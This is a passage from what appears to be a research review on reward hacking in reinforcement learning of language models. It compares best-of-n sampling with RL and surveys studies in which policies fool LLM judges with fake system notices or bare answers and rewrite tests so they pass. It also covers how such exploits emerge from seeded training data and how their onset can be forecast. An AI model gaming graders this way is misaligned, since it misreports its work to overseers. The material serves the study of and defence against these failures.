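| 72 | 91% | 74% | 571 |

By update 72, the run has drawn about 55,000 answers and uses the exploit in three quarters of them. The run that probably never saw the exploit drew more answers than that.

Best-of-n can also use partial credit, but it can't combine choices from different answers. With this reward, best-of-1,000 returns an answer containing just one of the choices about 74% of the time, two about 26% of the time, and the complete exploit 0.1% of the time.

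A trained model can combine the three choices that make up the exploit even when its training examples rarely do. Each choice appears in about 29% of the winners of best-of-64 under the partial reward, but the complete exploit appears in at most 0.0064% of them. A model trained on these winners that learned the frequency of each choice separately would produce all three together in $0.29^3$, or about 2.5%, of its answers. That is nearly 400 times as often as in its training examples, and best-of-n would need about 25,000 draws to match it. This calculation assumes the model treats the choices as independent. If it also learned that winners rarely contain two of them at once, it would combine them much less often.

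RL can also reach a rare exploit without partial credit when learning carries over between prompts. If the exploit is fairly common on a few prompts, RL can discover it there and may then use it on prompts where its initial probability was one in a million.

When running a best-of-n experiment, it therefore helps to know whether a partial exploit scores higher than an ordinary answer. A learned reward model might well score it higher, and so might a reward based on the share of software tests passed. A strict pass/fail judge gives no credit until the whole exploit works.

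### A puzzle that 128 attempts didn't solve

A set of coding experiments comes close to this example, except that the model has to find correct solutions rather than exploits. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by strips of coloured tape. They invented a small programming language for the solutions, so that no model could have seen it before. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours and reject all others.

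A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. With 100 test puzzles, that makes 12,800 failures in a row, which is still compatible with an average success rate of up to about one in 4,000. Sun and colleagues then trained the model in three ways:

- With a reward only for programs that passed every test, training stalled, because there was almost nothing to reinforce.
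- With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, the score rose at first but leveled off after about 100 steps. Fewer than 0.01% of the programs passed every test.
- With the partial reward first and the all-or-nothing reward afterwards, the model went through about 450 steps with a success rate below 1%, then suddenly improved and ended up solving nearly every puzzle.

The middle result is a reason for caution about the invented example, because partial credit alone didn't produce a complete solution here. It seems to have trained the model to write complete solutions just often enough for the stricter reward to reinforce them. They could still be rare, since 450 steps at 768 programs per step produce about 346,000 programs, and even a success rate of one in 10,000 would supply about 35 examples to reinforce.

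RL reached something here that best-of-128 missed on every puzzle. More sampling might also have reached it, but nobody drew a million programs per puzzle from the base model to find out.

The recipe also has limits. On a harder Manufactoria family, the partial reward rose only modestly and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Easier puzzles could stand in for partial credit, but only if they resembled the target. After some basic training, practice on puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target family, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers did not. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to whether learning carries over between prompts.

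### Does RL go beyond the base model?

Sun and colleagues were responding to a claim that RL mostly makes a model better at producing answers it could already give. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented the best-known evidence for it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When an error-free automatic checker picks the answer, pass@k is the success rate of best-of-k.

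"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared Qwen and Llama models before and after RL training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell.

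Yue and colleagues also tried six RL algorithms. On problems similar to the training set, even the model trained with the best of them scored 42.6 points lower on pass@1 than the base model did on pass@256. Predicting these runs from best-of-256 with a perfect checker would have overestimated their success rate by more than 40 points.

Two further checks support the claim that the trained models draw on abilities the base model already has. First, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model solved on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems. The second check used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the tokens of a text better on average. For two AIME24 problems, the RL-trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own lowest-perplexity answers.

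Perplexity is a weak test for rare, decisive steps, though. Take a 1,000-token answer that contains three tokens with a probability of 1% each, where the base model would nearly always write something else. Those tokens make the answer about a million times less likely but raise its perplexity by only about 1.4%. The three-choice exploit would therefore be hard to detect with this check.

The claim also depends on how large k may be. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. They argue that the base model succeeds at practical values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tried.

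### Why the curves cross

The repetition identity allows a sharper reading of these results. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability p. A perfect best-of-n policy solves it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so its pass@k is

$$1-\big((1-p)^n\big)^k = 1-(1-p)^{nk}$$

On problems where a policy imitates best-of-n perfectly, its pass@k equals the base model's pass rate at nk attempts, so it can never do worse than the base model at any k. The RL-trained models did worse once k was large enough, so they can't have been perfect best-of-n policies on all of those problems, for any n. On some problems, they had lost correct answers that the base model would occasionally give. With a pass/fail reward, the tilted distribution on a single prompt is also a best-of-n policy, so these models can't have been at the KL-regularized optimum on every problem either. However, many of the comparisons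 used problems outside the training set, where even a policy that had learned its training problems perfectly might not generalize.

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, found a similar loss in a coding experiment. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on competition problems from the CodeContests collection and tested it on 276 others. They also proposed a different training objective, max@k, which is the best score among k answers. It credits each answer according to the best score in every group of k that includes it, so a rare good answer counts for more.

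| Model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| GRPO, reward for the share of tests passed | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| GRPO, reward only for passing all tests | 9.2% | 22.7% |
| Training on the best of k answers | 24.8% | 55.3% |

GRPO with partial credit raised the share of problems solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved in 128, and it made the model's answers less varied. The gain at one attempt was small. Giving the original model a second attempt helped more, bringing it to 27.4% of problems solved. Without partial credit, training made the model much worse at both one and 128 attempts. Training on the best of k answers kept most of the gain at one attempt without the loss at 128.

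The loss at large k doesn't occur on every benchmark. Bagirov and colleagues also measured the average share of tests passed by the best of 128 programs. On a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, ordinary GRPO with extra updates per batch raised this share from 59.8% to 62.7% after four passes through the training data. On CodeContests, it stayed below the original model's 71.0% however long they trained. They suggest that the loss of variety may be less severe for some datasets or appear only at larger k.

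### New skills from old ones

Several other studies report that RL teaches a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models acquire new skills in RL by composing old ones. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses their test, a set of 24 simple functions for editing strings. A composed problem nests several functions, and the reward depends only on the final string. Adding RL after supervised training substantially improved accuracy on problems nested to different depths.

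*Composition-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea by joining ordinary problems so that the second requires the answer to the first. Training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The lower figures come from models that had RL on ordinary problems and could already solve many three-part problems. The extra training therefore made an existing ability more reliable but didn't open up problems that sampling would have missed.

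Sun and colleagues trained the Qwen model to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a container, with separate problems for features such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The trained model solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had only practised separately, compared with almost none before training. Its success rate stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path.

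Results in mathematics are less favorable. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate skills, often reaching above 69% accuracy, but found no improvement on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can join two working pieces, whereas a mathematical problem may need a new line of reasoning. They also cite ProRL, a study of prolonged RL training, which reported gains on two-dimensional letter puzzles that its base model handled poorly.

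Best-of-n may find a solution even when a model rarely succeeds in a single attempt. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time can seem unable to solve it, but it has about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Of the results on new skills described here, only the Manufactoria experiment reports that many attempts from the model before training.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tried to separate new strategies from old ones by controlling what the model knew before RL. They used arithmetic in a small number system with scrambled symbols, so that ordinary mathematical training would help little. Some problems required finding the result from the starting number, and others the starting number from the result. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions that reasoned forward from the start, backward from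 the result, or in a random mix of the two. These problems had two to five steps, and the RL problems had six to nine.

Before RL, the three versions had similar accuracy, about 80% on the easier problems. On the harder ones, the version that knew only forward reasoning leveled off at around 60%, and the one that knew only backward reasoning at around 50%. The version that had seen both reached at least 95% in all three training runs, mostly because it learned which method to use on which problem. Neither of the first two versions invented the method missing from its training. RL also helped the models make fewer mistakes when using a familiar method on longer problems.

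Best-of-n could reproduce much of the first effect, because the mixed version initially chose the better method about half the time, so eight attempts would include it at least once more than 99% of the time. Reducing mistakes over many steps is closer to the three-choice example, because each step can improve separately and the gains multiply. The experiment used one small model and one artificial task, so it can't rule out that RL finds new strategies elsewhere.

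### From correct answers to exploits

Nearly all of this evidence concerns skills. The experiments rewarded correct answers and then counted correct answers, so they don't show whether RL finds exploits that best-of-n misses. Best-of-n may find a trick for fooling a judge more easily than a correct solution to a hard problem, because the trick may be short while the solution can need a long chain of steps.

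A checker that grades only the final answer can be exploited, because it rewards correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME24, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the RL-trained model. There is no clear sign in these results that RL increased lucky guessing, but the samples are too small to rule it out.

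If exploits follow the same pattern as skills, best-of-n can be wrong about them in both directions. With a large n, it may return exploits that a trained model has stopped using, just as the base models in these studies solved problems that their trained versions no longer could. It may also miss an exploit that RL puts together from parts, if each part earns some reward.

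## Do samples from the starting model show which exploit RL will find first?

RL can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces it and is rewarded for it. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how often both will happen by sampling answers from the base model and checking which ones the judge accepts. According to the middle view, these samples show where reward hacking will begin.

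*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this view. It studies language models that grade mathematics by comparing each answer with a reference answer. These judges sometimes mark absurd answers as correct, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A developer can't tell from a list of a judge's flaws which one a policy will exploit, because the policy may never write the answers that trigger some of them.

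### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues multiply two rates. An exploit's propensity is how often the starting policy writes it, and its false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. The product is its exposure. They quote exposure per training step, and each step of their runs samples 256 answers, so

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Suppose the policy writes a pattern in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The pattern's exposure is about 3, so about three answers that use it should earn a reward in the first step.

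They expected the policy to exploit the pattern with the highest exposure first. They also reasoned that if an exploit starts to spread rapidly after a roughly fixed number of rewarded answers, the number of steps before that happens should be inversely proportional to exposure.

### Making rare exploits common enough to study

The experiment covered 14 patterns, nearly all from an earlier study of such judges. Besides the two above, they include random characters, a fake system notice that tells the grader to say yes, and a claim in French that the answer is correct. For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues submitted the same text as the answer to 471 problems (with fresh characters each time for the random one) and recorded how often each judge accepted it.

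They tested seven judges, ranging from half a billion to 35 billion parameters. The six whose accuracy they measured classified 93–99% of ordinary answers accurately, with correct and incorrect answers given equal weight.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used one of these 14 patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 answers to the candidate problems. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03.

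Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities directly. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with exploit texts. Each exploit pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that each pattern had each dose once.

Lyu and colleagues then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. Some runs used hard problems, which the base model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and others used easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 separate problems twice. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

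### The highest exposure came first

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first. The first pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity, but it had the highest product of the two.

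Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separates exploited patterns from the rest, using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores above a randomly chosen unexploited one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

| Score | Ranked the first exploited pattern top (12 runs) | AUROC (24 runs with the four main judges) |
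|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC gap between exposure and the false-positive rate is small, probably because either score is enough to rule out the many patterns that a judge never accepts. The two scores differ more in how well they predict which of the patterns that do fool the judge RL will find first.

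The last row shows that a more accurate judge isn't necessarily safer. Other researchers had fine-tuned a general reasoning model into a judge that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, up from 93.3%. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Starting from identical policies on the hard problems, RL exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

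No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. Of the 21 hard-problem runs with seeded exploits, 13 had a pattern at or above that level, and the policy exploited something in 12 of them. It exploited nothing in the eight runs without such a pattern.

The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Adding six later runs gives nine starting policies. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure for all nine policies, the highest false-positive rate for two, and the highest propensity for four.

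### Predictions recorded before training

A score that fits completed runs may not predict new ones. Lyu and colleagues therefore recorded predictions for ten more runs before training them.

Four of these runs repeated earlier ones with a rule that disabled one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering a flaw. Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four, while the false-positive rate identified it in none. Disabling the pattern exploited in the original run delayed hacking by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy exploited another.

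The other six runs compared exposure with each of its factors. In each run, only two patterns were seeded, and together they made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The pairs were chosen so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploited at step |
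|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 (predicted 82) |
| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | |
| A lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 (predicted 62) |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | |
| Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 (predicted 84) |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | |

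In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure came first. Predicting from the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in four of them, and from propensity alone in the other two.

The predicted steps come from a line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to the 12 main runs with exploitation. For a pattern with exposure x, it gives an onset at step

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

which is very close to one over exposure. An exposure of 2 gives step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives step 67. Before taking off, the exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers.

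All nine correctly predicted patterns took off within their recorded 90% windows, but these windows are wide. For example, one runs from step 44 to step 153 around a prediction of 82. The six two-pattern runs all took off early, at 62–73% of the predicted step, so the fit seems biased outside the runs it was fitted to, even though the windows were wide enough to cover the bias.

### Why the easy problems stayed clean

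The policy did not exploit any patterns on the easy problems, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4, almost five times the level that mattered on hard problems. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited patterns on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

Lyu and colleagues explain this by how GRPO assigns credit. In their runs, it divides each answer's distance from the average reward of its group of eight by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer gets

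$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems (q = 0.21) and about two thirds of those to easy ones (q = 0.64). An accepted answer gets a credit of 1.8 at the first rate and 0.7 at the second, so an exploit that the judge accepts gets about 2.6 times as much credit on hard problems.

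Rejections count as well. If a judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time but accepts 64% of answers overall, the pattern does slightly worse than average and gradually loses probability. On hard problems, where the judge accepts 21% overall, the same pattern does much better than average. Lyu and colleagues tried a score that multiplies propensity by this expected credit:

$$\text{propensity} \times \frac{\text{FPR} - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

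Here FPR is the false-positive rate and $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. This score's AUROC was 0.993, against 0.974 for exposure, mostly because it gives lower scores to the harmless patterns on easy problems. This was a secondary analysis, so the evidence is weaker. The hard and easy problems mixed two datasets in different proportions, and no run used problems from a single source, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

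### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, which training soon changes. In six runs, a second pattern took off after the first. In three of them, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5.

The second pattern always had the higher false-positive rate. If the first exploit, which the judge accepts 61% of the time, spreads until it makes up most of every group, the group's average reward is close to 61% and the exploit no longer earns credit. A pattern the judge accepts 90% of the time still beats that average, if the policy still writes it.

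Samples from the starting model don't show whether the policy will keep producing an exploit during training. In two runs, claims about "advanced algorithms" competed with claims about unnamed theorems. The theorem claim took over in the run where its starting exposure was 0.89, but not in the run where it was 1.35, because there the policy stopped producing the claim before it could benefit.

### How this bears on best-of-n

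Lyu and colleagues' audit samples answers from a fixed starting model, as best-of-n does. It doesn't run best-of-n, but sorts the answers by pattern and measures how often the judge accepts each pattern.

Since best-of-n with a pass/fail judge ends up returning random passing answers, a pattern's share of them approaches the following ratio, if acceptance rates are the same on every prompt:

$$\frac{\text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{share of all answers that the judge accepts}}$$

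The denominator is the same for every pattern, so counting the patterns among best-of-n's winners ranks them by exposure. Classifying the winners should therefore have revealed the same leading exploit as the audit, although nobody has checked this. Best-of-n has the advantage that its winners may include exploits no one had listed beforehand, whereas the audit can rank only the patterns its detectors cover.

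A score curve alone contains much less information. The proxy score of best-of-n depends only on the judge's total acceptance rate, and the gold score adds only how many winners are wrong. Neither curve shows whether the wrong winners share one exploit or contain unrelated mistakes, and neither separates propensity from the false-positive rate. Suppose one exploit appears in 4% of the policy's answers and the judge accepts it half the time, while another appears in 2% and the judge always accepts it. Both have the same exposure, and best-of-n returns them equally often. But on easy problems, where the judge accepts 64% of answers, GRPO would push the first down and the second up.

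Even classifying the winners would give little idea of how much hacking to expect from RL. In the run with "advanced algorithms" on hard problems, that pattern would have made up about 6% of best-of-n's winners at large n. The easy-problem pattern with an exposure of 9.4 would also have made up about 6%, assuming that the judge accepted 64% of answers. RL exploited "advanced algorithms" within 60 steps but never exploited the easy-problem pattern.

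All the exploits in these runs were also fairly common when RL started. An exposure of 1.92 means one answer in 133 uses the exploit and earns a reward, so a modest number of samples would find it. The results therefore support the middle view for exploits that best-of-n can also find, but they provide little evidence about the one-in-a-million exploits that the case against best-of-n relies on.

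### What happens without seeding

In three control runs, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on the same correct answers without any exploit texts, then trained it on hard problems against the most vulnerable of their main judges. The policy did not exploit the judge in 300 steps. This fits the exposure account, because at an exposure below 0.03, exploitation would start after step 10,000 if the fitted line held that far out.

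Other training setups suggest that it doesn't. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, gave Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let the model's answer replace the grading function. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers, which is about 0.23 answers per step at their batch size of 256. In every run they observed, the model was hacking within about 80 to 100 GRPO steps. The fitted line would have predicted a start after more than 1,200 steps.

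The line also fails to capture how the wait depends on rarity. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company research post, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model earned a hidden reward for using a particular word in a story. The word "forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of answers before training and reached half of all answers after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31%, about 25 times rarer, and took 45 steps. If the wait were inversely proportional to the starting rate, it would have taken about 275. Exponential growth would explain the shorter wait, because a rare word then needs only a few more doublings.

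The rarest word, "Tuesday", started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks are slow to emerge but not safe. That is a fair conclusion down to 0.16%, the lowest starting frequency tested. Every starting frequency in the table is a whole multiple of one in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may rest on a single answer.

Both of these setups used learning rates at least 70 times higher than Lyu and colleagues did, which probably explains part of the difference. The exposure threshold of 1.92 is therefore specific to one training recipe, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that a higher initial hacking rate doesn't guarantee earlier onset across recipes. This makes it hard to certify a model as safe. A pattern that never appears in the 4,000 samples Lyu and colleagues took per policy could still have a propensity of up to about 0.075%,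 close to the 0.09% that was enough in *Steering RL Training*.

### Small amounts of cheating in the training data

Ordinary fine-tuning data can also do this seeding by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a task from the Countdown numbers game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by changing the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, not used in training, records whether the model solved the original puzzle.

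Researchers collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, and the filter couldn't remove these solutions because it checked only whether they passed.

Of eight models that went straight to RL, two learned to hack. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the o4-mini solutions and ran RL again. All the fine-tuned models began RL with a hacking rate near zero, but the rate reached 96% by the end in the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, the same model's hacking rate stayed near zero.

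The Qwen model that had seen examples of o4-mini's cheating nearly always rewrote the test, while a smaller Qwen model that had learned to hack from RL alone always changed the target. The examples apparently made the first model more likely to rewrite the test, and RL then amplified that exploit.

Results for other models suggest that a near-zero starting rate is weak evidence of how much a model will hack after RL. Llama3.1-8B was given the same cheating examples and hardly hacked, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. Rewriting the test always works in this task, so exposure to the exploit depends only on the model's propensity to try it. Khalifa and colleagues describe the starting rates only as nearly zero, yet the final rates ranged from almost nothing to 96%. More precise measurements of the starting rates might have distinguished the models. In a later experiment with three small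 models and 2,000 fine-tuning examples, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking start earlier.

### Telling the model about the hacks

In other studies, researchers told the models about the exploit. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack in the company's production coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), those models learned about the hacks either from their prompts or from synthetic documents added to their training data. Their tendency to hack therefore came partly from information the researchers had supplied.

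Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models and programming problems that had three known loopholes. In one version, they described the hacks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most of the KL penalties the researchers tried. In the other version, they trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts about the hacks and didn't mention the hacks in the prompts.

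After reading these documents, the models mentioned the specific hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from 0–7%, but they very rarely used the hacks without a hint in the prompt. RL then taught both Olmo models to hack in two runs each, but did not teach either GPT-OSS model to hack in any run. Before RL, all four models knew the hacks but rarely used them, so neither sampling from the starting models nor testing their knowledge would, on its own, have shown which ones would learn to hack.

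In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI reports a similar difference between knowing a hack and using it. Its researchers wrote about 750 programming problems covering 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a checker that the exploit fools and hints that make the exploit possible to discover. They tried many variations of RL on Qwen 3 models, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. The exposure account predicts this when a judge is easy to fool but the policy seldom tries.

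After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the exploits in a new set when explicitly asked to hack. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used the new exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. So the two models had about the same ability to hack but very different propensities to do so.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

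Direct sampling requires many answers when exploits are rare. One of Lyu and colleagues' runs draws 76,800 answers, so an exploit with a propensity of one in 76,800 should appear about once. To be 95% confident that the propensity is below that level, an auditor would need about 230,000 answers without any examples of the exploit, three times as many as the run draws.

EleutherAI tried a cheaper approach called importance sampling. The idea is to sample from a source that produces exploits often, then correct for how unlikely its output would be under the model being studied. If $E_i$ is 1 when attempt i is an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

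$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the opening of the model's reasoning in attempt $i$, $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the source writes that opening, and $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the model being studied writes it. If the source writes an opening with probability 1/10 and the model being studied would write it with probability 1/10,000, an exploit that follows it counts as 1/1,000 of an exploit.

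The researchers wanted openings that lead to exploits but still sound like the model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploit solutions without any reasoning, then let the copy reason. They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b while fine-tuning it to exploit, and compared the method's estimates with rates from ordinary sampling.

| Checkpoint | Exploit rate, ordinary sampling | Exploit rate, importance sampling |
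|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They got close only when exploits were common enough to find by ordinary sampling. Some later estimates exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a probability.

The early failure occurred because the copied model's openings contained explicit reasoning about how to exploit the problem, while most early exploits didn't start that way. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. The model had not been trying to cheat but happened to write code that fooled the checker. Deliberate exploits became common only later, so trying to predict hacks by looking for deliberate cheating misses most early exploits.

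Exploits with a fixed wording avoid this problem, because the model's probability of writing the text can be computed directly. When Lyu and colleagues replaced sampled propensity with the computed probability of each pattern's text, the AUROC was 0.976, about the same as before. But EleutherAI's programs can exploit a checker in many wordings, and the computed probability of example exploits predicted which kinds would emerge no better than chance.

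The trend in EleutherAI's importance-sampling estimates was more useful than their level. The slope over just the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later exceeded a 10% rate from the ten in which it didn't. The test was easy, as EleutherAI acknowledges, because eight of those ten cases came from models fine-tuned on unrelated data and the experiment used fine-tuning instead of RL. Measuring a trend also takes more than one checkpoint, so a developer can't do it with the starting model alone.

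## How the training recipe changes when hacking takes over

Best-of-n gives the same results for a given base model and reward, whatever training follows. If two RL runs use that model and reward but begin hacking at very different steps, a forecast based only on base-model samples can't be right about both. The difference must come from chance or from the training recipe, which includes the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt.

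Deng and colleagues measured how much the training recipe matters by running GRPO 325 times on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for coding interviews. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 combinations of model and training settings. The runs produced more than 19.3 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU-hours.

Each run had one of two loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would grade the program but didn't show its code, so the model could write its own version that passed anything. In the other 20, a check ran only the examples printed in the prompt, so the model could hard-code their answers. A program earned full reward by passing either the complete hidden tests or the weaker check.

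Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. This is much later than the 5-point rise that Lyu and colleagues used in their experiments with LLM judges.

### One starting model, many onsets

Deng and colleagues kept the starting model fixed and found that the onset of hacking shifted substantially when they changed the prompt order, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt. Onset also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe. In one comparison, one policy took much longer to reach the halfway mark than another, even though it had hacked more often before training.

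A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose each update adds a fixed amount s to the log-odds of hacking. A model that starts with a hacking rate of p then reaches 50% after

$$t = \frac{1}{s}\,\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

steps. The table uses invented values.

| Starting hacking rate | Onset if s = 0.1 | Onset if s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | step 46 | step 92 |
| 0.1% | step 69 | step 138 |

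A model that starts with a 1% hacking rate under the slower recipe reaches onset 23 steps later than a model that starts at 0.1% under the faster one. Cutting the starting rate p from 1% to 0.1% increases the time to onset by half, while halving s doubles it. We can estimate p by sampling from the base model, but s depends on the training recipe.

Sampling more answers per prompt made hacking start earlier, probably because a larger batch is more likely to contain a rare hack. Starting with easy problems, a common choice in RL, also led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end of the run, when few correct answers remain to compete with hacks.

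They varied only settings within GRPO. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with two related methods, DAPO and RLOO, and finds that the choice of algorithm matters too. With a 2-billion-parameter model, GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward and the most robust to an exploitable reward. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DAPO had the lowest hacking rate, 45.5%.

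### Simulating a run without training the model

Since full runs are expensive, Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that tracks how often the model would solve, hack or fail each training problem. It works in five steps:

1. Estimate the starting rates by sampling the untrained model. For the run_tests() loophole, this took 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million in total.
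2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step and draw simulated answers from their current rates.
3. Compare each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use the result to update the rates for every problem, including those outside the batch.
5. Repeat until the end of the run, then simulate the whole run again, 100 times in total, to get a range of onsets.

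Step 4 contains most of the model. For each problem, the simulator stores a shift Δ in the log-odds of hacking relative to failing, and another for solving. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (1+\eta A)\,\Delta + \eta\, b$$

Here η varies with the learning rate. The term A amplifies or weakens the shift that training has already caused, and b adds a new shift. Both A and b depend on which answers were sampled in the batch.

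The terms A and b also let hacking spread between problems. The simulator gives each problem one set of numbers for how strongly its answers affect other problems, and another for how strongly other problems' answers affect it. A hack on one problem can therefore raise the hacking rate on a problem where the model has never hacked.

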